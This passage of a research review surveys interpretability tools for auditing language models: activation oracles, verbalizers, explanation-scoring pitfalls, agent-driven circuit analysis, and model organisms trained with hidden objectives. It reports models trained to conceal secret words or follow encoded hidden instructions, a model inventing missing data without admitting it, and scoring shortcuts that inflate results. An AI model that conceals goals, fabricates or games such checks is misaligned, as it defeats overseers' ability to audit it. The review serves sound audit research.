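An auditor with a specific suspicion may prefer to question a model that can read activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take activations and a question as input and answer in text. They used about a million training examples with known answers. These included questions about the instructions in a model's system prompt, yes-or-no questions such as whether a text was positive, and tasks that required predicting the words just before or after the text that produced the activations.

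The oracles could then answer questions very different from those in their training. In one test, researchers had trained models to hint at a secret word without writing it. An oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, a model followed a hidden instruction given in encoded form. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

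Oracles are easier to direct than natural language autoencoders, but their answers are harder to trust because an oracle can infer a plausible answer from the question. If a researcher asks whether a model thinks its user is Russian, the oracle can guess yes, whereas a verbalizer that mentions Russian unprompted had no such cue. Karvonen and colleagues note that their oracles often guess wrongly and will usually answer even when they have little evidence. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, rewording a question raised or lowered the scores by up to ten percentage points.

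*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a report on tests with Qwen3 models, found similar problems. A judge model rated 49.4% of the oracle's answers as vague or generic. When the researchers asked the oracle to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, it kept giving 10 and 12, even when the correct answer was −8,369. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tries to remove the cue by using two models. One turns the activation into text without seeing the question, and the other answers the question from that text alone.

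### Text inversion

A verbalizer or an oracle could also produce plausible text by recovering the words around an activation and commenting on them, without detecting anything else about the model's internal state. This is known as text inversion. A tool that did this would be almost useless for an audit, because the auditor already has those words.

There is strong evidence that this happens with earlier tools. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them on questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, the better tool was right 64% of the time on average. The same model scored 64% when it received the original text and no activations. Ministral, another 8-billion-parameter model, scored higher with the text alone (68%) than the tool did (61%).

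Li and colleagues then trained a subject model on facts about invented people and their tastes, which could not have been in the verbalizer's training data. Both tools scored zero on all six kinds of fact. When the researchers instead trained only the verbalizer on the facts, the trained tool gave the "right" answers between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the kind of fact. Those answers came from the verbalizer's own training, but the tool presented them as information from the subject model.

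Activation oracles did somewhat better on a similar test by Karvonen and colleagues, in which the text contained only an invented person's name. They recovered about 14% of the facts from open models and 35% from Claude Haiku 3.5. But in the tests on Qwen3, an oracle's answers depended little on anything beyond the words. The researchers collected 54 neutral phrases that appeared both when the model was working on a complete problem and when the problem lacked necessary information. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 cases, and it never correctly identified what was missing. This does not prove that the oracle ignored the activations, which may have carried little information at those phrases about what was missing.

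Other results are difficult to explain by text inversion. In the same tests, the researchers pushed a model slightly towards talking like a pirate. The oracle detected a change while the model's writing still looked almost normal, but a language model reading only that writing did not.

Torrielli and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that at least some of what natural language autoencoders report comes from the model's internal state and not just from the prompt. They made three copies of each of four open models and trained one copy to conceal the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". They gave all three copies the same prompt, which contained none of these words, and used a verbalizer trained on the original model to describe their activations. The copy's own secret word appeared in the descriptions at 12% to 25% of positions in the prompt, and a word belonging to another copy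 at no more than 2.8%. A verbalizer that only recovered the prompt would have produced the same descriptions for all three copies. However, a single word that researchers have deliberately trained into a model may be unusually easy to read.

Training still encourages descriptions of the text, because describing it is an efficient way to earn the reward. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An autoencoder that read the activations at 12 consecutive positions reached about 0.8, and its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A high FVE can therefore come largely from information already visible in the text.

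One remedy is to change the training examples. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes training data with questions that an oracle can't answer just by recovering the nearby text. The resulting oracles were less vague and invented less, but the improvements were modest.

### Tests on auditing tasks

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the descriptions help answer the kinds of questions that come up in an audit. Their first tests covered things a model may pick up from a text but cannot report: the age of a blog's author, the period a book dates from, and the native language of a person writing in English. They asked Qwen3-8B about these using 32 different wordings. With almost every wording, it did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself.

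This suggests that the descriptions revealed information Qwen could not easily express. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with access to a stronger model might gain little from the descriptions on questions like these. The descriptions would be more useful for auditing a frontier model, because no stronger model would be available to read the text.

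In another test, of whether the descriptions reveal fabrication, the researchers gave 62 clerical tasks to Qwen that it could not complete, and kept the cases in which it invented the missing information without admitting it. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records". The false-alarm rate on transcripts without fabrication was about 1%, but the detection rate varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare versions of the method.

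In a harder test, Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. A judge then used the description to decide whether the misleading mark had caused Qwen's error. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They cite *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), in which Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found that natural language autoencoders were no better than the transcript alone for predicting how a change to the prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Alignment audits depend heavily on such predictions.

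Training for longer did not reliably help either. Every score rose steeply in the first 100 of the 500 rounds. After that, the autoencoders kept improving at naming secret words, but they got worse at revealing when a book was written and which technique Qwen might have used to solve a maths problem. The reconstruction reward improved throughout.

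## What do the scores given to automated explanations measure?

Labels for single features usually come with a score, which is often the only evidence that anyone has checked them. The score's meaning depends on what the scorer has to predict from the label and on which texts are in the test.

### The main tests

Simulation, which OpenAI used in its 2023 work on GPT-2, is the most detailed test. The scorer reads the explanation and predicts the feature's activation on every token of some test texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations:

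r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(pₜ − p̄)²)

Here aₜ is the actual activation on token t, pₜ is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages. The sums run over every token in the test texts. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and random guessing gives about 0. Doubling every prediction leaves the score unchanged, so simulation tests the pattern of activity but not its size.

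Detection is cheaper. The scorer reads the explanation and says, for each text, whether the feature is active anywhere in it. A common way to grade the answers is balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ × (share of activating texts accepted + share of non-activating texts rejected)

Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure and on the AUC, which some papers report instead. The AUC is the probability that the scorer rates a random activating text above a random non-activating one.

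Fuzzing is a version of detection that works at the level of individual tokens. The test marks some tokens in each text, and the scorer judges whether they fit the explanation. In activating texts, the test marks tokens where the feature is active, and in the other texts it marks tokens where the feature is inactive.

All three tests concern when a feature is active, not how it affects the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test addresses the effect on output by having a judge match a label to one of three sets of text. When He and colleagues applied this test to labels from five interpreters for two layers of Gemma 2 27B, the judge was right 61% to 68% of the time in one layer and 33% to 40% of the time in the other. Guessing would give 33%, so the second layer's labels were almost no help in predicting what its features do.

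### A detection score worked by hand

Take the invented feature that responds to things ceasing to be valid, and give it the faulty label "expiry dates on food". A small detection test might look like this:

| Text | Is the feature active? | Scorer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Best before 12 March" | Yes | Yes |
| "The yoghurt expired on Tuesday" | Yes | Yes |
| "Check the use-by date on the chicken" | Yes | Yes |
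| "Her visa runs out in June" | Yes | No |
| "The offer ends at midnight" | Yes | No |
| "The yoghurt arrived on Tuesday" | No | No |
| "We packed the cheese on 3 May" | No | Yes |
| "The match starts at noon" | No | No |
| "She painted the fence green" | No | No |
| "Trains to Leeds leave hourly" | No | No |

The scorer accepts three of the five activating texts and rejects four of the five non-activating texts, so the balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.6 + 0.8) = 0.7.

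If two more texts about old food replaced the ones about the visa and the special offer, and a random sentence replaced the one about cheese, the same faulty label would score 1.0, as a correct label would.

### How much the settings matter

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how far choices like these affect real scores. They used SAEs for two open models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features in each experiment. They varied four parts of the procedure:

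- **The collection of texts.** They used two general collections (the Pile and C4), Wikipedia and computer code.
- **The draw.** They made five random selections of ten examples from a feature's 100 strongest.
- **The interpreter.** Either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini wrote the explanation.
- **The wording.** They tested each explanation along with three paraphrases of it.

For comparison, they also scored three different SAE designs with everything else fixed. Gemini Flash was always the scorer. The table shows the percentage of variance in scores from each source, using figures from the paper's appendix.

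| Model and test | Texts | Draw | Interpreter | Wording | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia, detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Apertus, simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus, detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Apertus, fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |

The choice of SAE never accounted for more than 15% of the variation in scores, and usually accounted for 3% or less. Researchers often use these scores to argue that one SAE is better than another, but a difference between the scores in two papers could easily come from their using different test texts.

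The exact shares depend on which settings the researchers chose to vary. Some differences between datasets are not a fault in the test, since a feature for legal prose should score differently on computer code. This is a weaker explanation for the Pile and C4, which are similar text datasets. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on one overlapped with the top ten on the other no more than expected by chance.

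Fuzzing scores depended more on an explanation's wording than a test of meaning should. When the researchers paraphrased the explanations, stable differences between features accounted for only about a quarter of the variance in fuzzing scores, compared with more than 80% for simulation and detection.

Scores for single features could change even more. For one Pythia feature, all five draws produced nearly identical explanations, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 every time.

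The average simulation score across Pythia features ranged from −0.12 on one draw of examples to 0.52 on another. If the examples had varied independently for each feature, most of that variation would have cancelled out in an average over more than 200 features. The draws probably differed in some way that affected all the features at once. If so, part of the 50% attributed to the draw in the table may come from a quirk of this pipeline that other pipelines may not share.

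### Scoring well without the explanation

A test can also contain clues to its own answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) looked for such clues in several public scoring pipelines. The main data were 500 random features from an SAE for GPT-2 Small, with 1,001 stored fuzzing tests, from Neuronpedia, a website that stores features with their explanations and scores.

In these tests, the number of marked tokens indicated whether a text was activating. The pipeline marked a token in an activating text only if its activation was at least 30% of the highest in that text. In the non-activating texts, it marked a fixed number of tokens, based on how many tokens were active at all in the activating texts. This number was usually larger, so non-activating texts had 3.6 marks on average and activating texts had 1.9.

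Chen wrote a rule that counts the marks and outputs "yes" unless the count matches the number used for non-activating texts. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored the explanations. Chen had to supply that number in advance. A version that didn't need it reached 0.902 on 500 new features, where the language models reached 0.844, but it had no clear advantage in a small set of tests on a Gemma model. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the pipeline's code.

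In simulation, the clue was a token's position. Neuronpedia cuts its activating examples to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, and in 91% of them the peak is on the middle token. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the others gives an average correlation of 0.732. On 49 of the features, this beat both language models that Chen tested as simulators.

Scorers may not use a clue that is available to them. Chen redrew the marks so that their number and position no longer revealed the answer. The mark-counting rule then did no better than chance, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001, so that model had apparently not relied on the marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have used their position, since it accepted activating texts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, but those texts may instead have been harder to judge.

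Chen also did not find that the clues put features in the wrong order. One scorer ranked 49 features on the Neuronpedia texts and on new texts without the position clue, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73. The problem is the level of the scores, because counting marks gives a fuzzing score of 0.97, which is higher than a seemingly good score of 0.84.

Chen therefore proposes that a score should count as evidence about an explanation only if it meets two conditions:

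score(real explanation) > S and score(shuffled explanation) ≤ S

Here S is the highest score that any rule in a chosen set achieves on the same test without the explanation. A shuffled explanation is one taken from another feature. The set of rules limits how reliable the comparison is, because nobody can list every possible shortcut.

The paper recommends four checks:

- Report the best explanation-free score next to every ordinary one.
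- Cut test texts at random positions, and keep the marker that the model normally receives at the start of a text. Without this marker, activations that Chen recomputed on the stored texts had a median correlation of only 0.08 with the originals.
- Mark non-activating texts in the same pattern as activating ones.
- For simulation, report how much of the score comes from picking the right tokens within each text. In OpenAI's 2023 data, knowing only the average activation of each text would give a score of 0.288, well above the 0.160 that GPT-4 achieved.

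On new texts cut at random positions, a commercial model called Jev predicted activity with a correlation of 0.331 when given the real explanations and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. A baseline that predicted the middle token scored 0.003. The real explanations clearly improved Jev's predictions, although most of the variation in activity remained unpredicted.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

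Even a test without shortcuts may reward explanations of features that don't matter. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) examined this by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Llama 3.1 70B then explained and scored 100 features from each SAE.

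In many settings, features of the random networks scored about as well as features of the trained ones in both fuzzing and detection. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell to around chance only in a control where each token received a new random representation every time it appeared, which removed any consistent link between tokens and activations.

This is possible because a random network still processes the same word in much the same way each time. Many of its features respond to a single word, so their activity is easy to predict. One feature in an untrained Pythia model was active on the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. The interpreter's label began "Nouns denoting people who train others", which gave the feature a meaning it did not have.

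Heap and colleagues also found features in trained networks, but not in random ones, that were active on many different words and still matched their explanations. They do not conclude that SAEs find nothing useful in trained models. An average score does not distinguish these features from ones that activate on a single word, so an auditor should run the same procedure on a randomised copy of the subject model and measure how many different words activate each feature.

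In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model but randomized parts of the SAE. In one version, each feature's direction started out random, and training could rotate it by at most about 37 degrees. GPT-4o mini explained 200 features and tested each explanation on 50 activating and 50 non-activating texts. The average accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE.

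The restricted SAE even matched the normal one in a causal test, scoring 0.73 against 0.72. The test measures whether altering feature activations can change one fact the model recalls about a city, such as its country, without disturbing others, such as the language spoken there. The method learns which set of features to alter, so a good score shows that some combination of features works, not that each feature has the meaning on its label.

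These comparisons are less damaging than they first appear, because 37 degrees leaves plenty of room to learn. When the directions were fixed completely, the causal score fell to about 0.6. When the part of the SAE that determines when each feature is active was fixed instead, only about 30% of features had explanations that scored above 0.7. Learning makes a difference, but the usual scores can fail to reflect much of it.

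### Finding the intruder

A low score may mean that the feature is incoherent or that the interpreter described it badly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, separate these possibilities by leaving out the explanation. In each trial of their test, a judge sees five short texts, four that activate a feature and one intruder that does not, and tries to pick the intruder. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time. The four activating texts in a trial come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, so the test covers weak activity as well as strong.

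The researchers took the test themselves on 56 features from SmolLM2 135M, a very small model. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the examples came from the strongest tenth. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test, and the rank correlation between its scores and the human ones was 0.85. It generally did worse than the people, so it was not finding patterns they had missed. On a smaller set of 40 features, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and of 0.86 and 0.69 with Claude's. These figures are rough because each feature had only three to five questions.

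This is good evidence that a language model can stand in for a person when judging whether a feature's examples belong together. It is weaker evidence about labels, because neither the people nor Claude had to say what the examples had in common. The larger models agreed somewhat more closely with one another (0.85 to 0.91) than with the human judges (0.77 to 0.84). This could be because the human scores were based on fewer questions or because the models make some of the same mistakes.

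The test can also show whether a feature's meaning changes with how strongly it activates. In another version, all five texts activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength. When four texts came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the odd one 51% of the time. So for many features, the texts that produce weak activation look different from those that produce strong activation.

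A feature can pass the intruder test without being important. A feature from a random network that responds only to the word "trainers" would probably pass easily, since four of the texts would have that word highlighted and the fifth would not.

### What a high score supports

Suppose a label scores 0.95 for detection, beats every known rule that doesn't use an explanation, and does much better than a shuffled label. An auditor can conclude that the label predicts when the feature is active on texts like those in the test.

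That conclusion does not extend to rare inputs. If jailbreaks make up 0.1% of the texts that activate the feature, a random sample of 50 activating texts has only about a 5% chance of including one. If the sample included one and the label failed on it, balanced accuracy would fall by just 0.01, so a label could be wrong about every jailbreak and keep its high score. Enlarging the random sample helps slowly, so an auditor who cares about jailbreaks needs to test the label on them directly.

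The dictionary may also lack a feature for something rare. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some of them thousands of times more common than others. The SAEs' reconstructions explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Scores for labels can't reveal such gaps, because a missing feature has no label to score.

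A high score is not evidence about a model's goals, because the features of a network with random weights, which has no goals, can score about as well as those of a trained model. Even an accurate label doesn't show what the model uses the feature for, as with the features related to lying in Claude 3 Sonnet.

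## Do AI agents explain circuits correctly?

To learn what a model uses a feature or an attention head for, an auditor has to explain the circuit it belongs to. Several research groups now give this work to AI agents. The explanations are hard to score, because a claim such as "this head suppresses the repeated name" does not predict an activation for each token, which a program could check against the real one. Researchers usually test the agent on a circuit that people have already explained and see whether it reaches the same conclusions.

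Haklay and colleagues ran a test of this kind on six published circuits. Their agent scored fairly well, but they then found several reasons not to trust the scores.

### An agent's attempt at six published circuits

The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, had to work out what each component of a circuit does, but did not have to find the circuit. For each one, it received a list of the components and 20 prompts for the task. GPT-2 Small uses the smallest circuit, which has eight attention heads, to complete three-letter acronyms. LLaMA-7B uses the largest, which has 64, to track which object is in which box. Two circuits complete the sentence about Mary and John, one in GPT-2 Small and one in Pythia-160M. Of the other two, one picks a year later than a given year and one recalls the colour of an object.

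The agent had three main tools. It could see which earlier tokens a head attends to, or takes information from. It could use the logit lens to convert a component's output directly into next-token probabilities. It could also run activation patching on prompts it wrote itself.

Head 9 of layer 9 is part of the GPT-2 circuit for Mary and John. The human researchers call it a "name mover" because it copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. The agent first noticed that the head attended mostly to the person who was not giving, such as Joseph when Gregory was the giver. It proposed five explanations, then tested the head on sentences about talking and listening, with three people, and with the names in a different order. It concluded that the head finds the human recipient of an action and promotes that person's name.

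Once the agent had explained every component, Claude sorted the components into groups with a shared function, without running more experiments. GPT-5 acted as the judge and matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions. The researchers then calculated three measures of accuracy:

- **Component functionality accuracy** is the share of components whose explanation the judge matched to the right published description.
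- **Cluster functionality accuracy** applies the same idea to the descriptions of groups. If a group contains three name movers and one head of another type, and the judge matches its description to name movers, the group scores 75%. The measure is the average over all groups.
- **Component assignment accuracy** does not use the judge. A program pairs the agent's groups with the published ones so that they overlap as much as possible, and counts the share of components that end up in the right group.

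For comparison, the researchers gave Claude a fixed set of results from the same tools and asked for explanations in a single pass. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component, but did only about as well as this baseline. Neither consistently matched the human experts.

### Errors in the answer key

These measures count every disagreement with the published explanation as the agent's mistake, but sometimes the published explanation is doubtful. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 examples of general text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The head may fit its label better on sentences like the one about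 Mary and John, but in that case the label should include that restriction.

The circuit that tracks objects in boxes has a similar problem on a larger scale. The researchers who found it labelled 40 heads "value fetchers", which are supposed to attend to the correct object and copy it to the end of the prompt. In a check on 500 examples, 28 of the 40 attended most strongly to the correct object less than half the time. One of these heads attended most strongly to the correct object in only 17% of cases, and its output pointed to a wrong object from the prompt in 66%. The label may describe what the heads achieve together, but an agent that described this head accurately would lose marks for not matching the label.

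### Reaching the right answer without the experiments

The accuracy measures also don't assess how a system reached its explanation. In one experiment on the Mary and John circuit, the agent replaced the people with a company and its client to test whether a head responded to grammatical roles or only to people. The one-shot baseline could not run such a test, but the agent got no credit for running it. A real audit would have no published explanation to compare with, so the experiments would be the main evidence a reviewer could examine.

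A language model may also have read the published explanation during training. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 without giving it any experimental results. Claude named the individual heads and their functions, and put at least 16 of the 18 heads in the right group. GPT-5, which served as the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

This was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms. It also reproduced the published findings imperfectly, so an imperfect score does not prove that a model is working from evidence alone.

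Even without remembering a circuit, a model can often guess how it works. Claude did not recognise the circuit for objects in boxes, but from one example prompt it produced an outline similar to the published one, in which some attention heads link objects to boxes and later heads retrieve the right object. Guessing is even easier for the circuit that picks a later year, which has eight attention heads and four MLPs (layers that process each position in the text separately). In the published explanation, all the heads find the starting year and all the MLPs favour later years, so a model can put a component in the right group just by knowing its type.

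To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers corrupted the results that its tools returned:

corrupted result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The results are genuine at α = 0 and fully scrambled at α = 1. If Claude were only reciting the published answer, its accuracy should hardly change as α rises. On the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2, both systems became substantially less accurate once α passed 0.7, so memory alone cannot explain their scores.

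Below that level, accuracy barely fell. The interpreter may have filled the gaps from memory, but the real pattern may also have remained visible. Suppose a head puts 90% of its attention on the recipient's name. At α = 0.6, the name still gets about 36%, while the shuffling puts about 54% on some other token. If the shuffling differs from prompt to prompt, the larger peak moves around while the smaller one stays on the recipient's name, so an interpreter that compares ten prompts can tell which one is real.

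The experiment also cannot rule out that memory helped the agent when the results were genuine. The agent had instructions to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so even if it knew the published answer, it might have reported what the scrambled data suggested. It could still have benefited from its memory when the data matched the published answer.

### Rediscovering the capitals circuit

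Systems that explain circuits made of neurons or features face the same difficulty. A common test case is the circuit that produces the answer "Austin" to the Dallas question. Several groups have already published descriptions of this circuit.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that traces the neurons behind an answer, sorts them into groups and uses language models to describe each group. In Llama 3.1 8B, it labelled one group "Dallas Texas". Switching this group off cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Memorised text cannot account for this effect, because the researchers measured it in Llama. But a language model can describe the circuit more easily if its training data discussed it, or if the model can infer how anyone would answer the question.

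In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) automated only the step of grouping features. This can take a researcher one to two hours per graph, while GPT-5 mini did it for about five cents on small graphs. In 97 of 100 questions about capitals, it formed a group for the unstated state or country. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. However, the examples in GPT-5 mini's instructions included US states, which suited the instructions to this task. On arithmetic, the group labels were too coarse to capture the circuit's known structure.

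Patel and colleagues also compared GPT-5 mini's groups of features with human ones on 15 graphs. A judge model read a description of a group and tried to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. The judge was right 81% of the time for GPT-5 mini's groups, when these were similar in size to the human ones, and 67% of the time for the human groups. But GPT-5 mini had an advantage because it had formed its groups by reading the same kind of feature descriptions that the judge was choosing from. When the judge instead had to pick the texts that activated a group's features, it was right 82% of the time for both kinds of group.

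### The swap test

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no human explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output.

An attention head has two sets of weights. The key and query weights (KQ) determine which tokens it attends to, and the value and output weights (OV) determine what information it passes on. The researchers exchange each set separately and compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

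dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ × (√JSD_KQ(h₁, h₂) + √JSD_OV(h₁, h₂))

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, which equals 0 when they are identical. The distance between two heads is the average of how much the output changes when they swap KQ weights and how much it changes when they swap OV weights. The researchers measured this distance for every pair of heads in a circuit, using 40 prompts.

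A grouping is good if heads are close to the others in their group and far from the rest. The silhouette score expresses this for each head as

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the head's average distance to the others in its group, and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The score for a whole grouping is the average over its heads. It approaches 1 for tight, well-separated groups and is negative if heads tend to be closer to some other group than to their own.

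| Circuit | Random groups | Expert groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | One-shot, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

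The agent's groupings were better than random ones in all five circuits but usually worse than the experts'. In four of the circuits, groupings with higher swap scores tended to agree more with the published ones, which suggests that the test is meaningful. In Pythia-160M, swap scores and agreement were almost unrelated.

The experts' scores are also low, at 0.21 or less. Either the published groups are not very distinct, or the distance is a rough measure of function. The distance could mislead when heads have little influence on the output, since exchanging their weights would barely change it, even if their functions differ. Two heads with the same function might also appear different if they are in different layers and receive differently encoded information.

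The test's main limitation for an audit is that it checks the groups but not their descriptions. An agent that grouped the name movers perfectly but described them as verb detectors would get the same score as one that described them correctly. An agent could also score well by remembering the published groups. The researchers present the test as a proof of concept that avoids only some of the problems they found, and suggest using it to choose between several runs of the same system.

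### Circuits built from known programs

A cleaner way to rule out memory is to test agents on circuits that have a known answer but no published explanation. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, did this with 84 small transformers containing 163 components to explain. Each transformer began as a short program, for example one that calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". A compiler turned the program into a transformer. Earlier researchers then trained a more natural-looking network in which each component performs a particular step of the program, so the correct explanation of each component is known. The collection also included two versions of the Mary and John task, which Khan and colleagues left out.

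The agent observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and writes code for a causal intervention to test it. If the hypothesis fails, the agent tries another, up to a limit of three. It then assigns each component to one of five categories, describes its role and states what the whole circuit does. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the descriptions, and the lower grade counted. Human raters separately judged the agent's test plans for 17 components.

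| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Right description of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Code runs without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The category scores are less impressive than they look because an agent could get 64% of the categories right without running any experiments. In this collection, 32 of the 43 attention heads combine information from several positions into a summary, and 72 of the 120 MLPs transform each position separately, so the agent would only need to give every head the first category and every MLP the second.

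The task descriptions are also a weak test of circuit analysis, because the agent sees examples of the model's inputs and outputs and could infer the task from them. It is instructed to trust the examples if they conflict with what it found inside the model. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, which used the same Claude model without the fixed procedure. It described the task correctly just as often, but it ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the model it was supposed to analyze.

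The role descriptions depend most on the experiments, and even the best model scored only 0.59 on them.

### Why the agents' tests failed

The three stronger models rarely proposed hypotheses that their observations did not support, but each had a different weakness in testing those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's tests were often incomplete, although its code almost always ran. Common coding errors included arrays of the wrong shape, misused software libraries, and positions that were off by one because the agent did not count the marker at the start of the text. After five attempts, the agent had to decide with the evidence it had, and GPT-5.4 left more components unresolved than Claude or Gemini did.

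Working code does not help if the experiment tests the wrong thing. In the network that calculates the fraction of "x" letters, an attention head averages a signal equally over all earlier positions. One agent described the averaging correctly but wrongly added that the head attends more to positions containing "x". One test plan for this head was to replace its output with an average value and check whether the model's answers got worse. That would show that the head is needed, but the result would be much the same whether the head attends to all positions equally or favours "x".

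Testing hypotheses still improved the results. Removing this stage lowered the share of correct task descriptions from 83% to 69% for Gemini and from 75% to 65% for Claude. The drop was only three percentage points for GPT-5.4, whose tests often failed to run.

These networks are much smaller and simpler than a real language model, so Khan and colleagues also tested their agent on ten components that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. They deliberately included four components whose outputs seem related to the answer but which the model doesn't need. Human raters judged eight of Claude's ten descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's, and one of Gemini's. Gemini had written the best descriptions of the small networks, but here it often concluded that a component helped produce the answer because the component's output correlated with it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but Gemini's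 result suggests that success on small artificial circuits may not carry over to real ones.

Claude's work on one of the ten components, an attention head, shows the benefit of a good test. Claude first proposed that the head carries the third number to the end of the sum. Removing the head did not lower accuracy, which on its own would have suggested that the head does nothing. Claude instead proposed that the head is a backup. It then removed the head along with two others that do the same job, and accuracy fell well below the level reached when only those two were removed.

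Newer models still have difficulty interpreting results. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a ready-made tool for measuring features in Gemma 2 9B, so they had less code to write. The agents had to find the feature that best represents a concept, such as text in Portuguese. The best agent score for telling the concept apart from similar texts was 92.9, close to the 98.9 for features chosen by experts. Another test measured whether amplifying the feature made the model write about the concept or in the language. The best agent score there was 31.5, against 57.8 for the experts' features.

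Some agents had the evidence they needed and misread it. In a search for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in Portuguese and English, found that a candidate feature was more active on the English one (4.50 versus 3.81), and submitted it anyway. But it correctly rejected a candidate cat feature after finding that the feature was also active on "Copycat killer".

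## Do automated audits find flaws that were planted on purpose?

Scores for labels and circuits measure how well an agent does single steps of an investigation. An audit combines many such steps to judge a whole model, and an agent could explain dozens of features correctly but miss the one that matters. To test whether that judgment is right, researchers need a model whose flaw they already know, so they deliberately train a flaw into an ordinary model. They call the result a model organism.

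### How the test works

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the basic format, in which researchers train a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then ask teams who don't know the objective to investigate the model.

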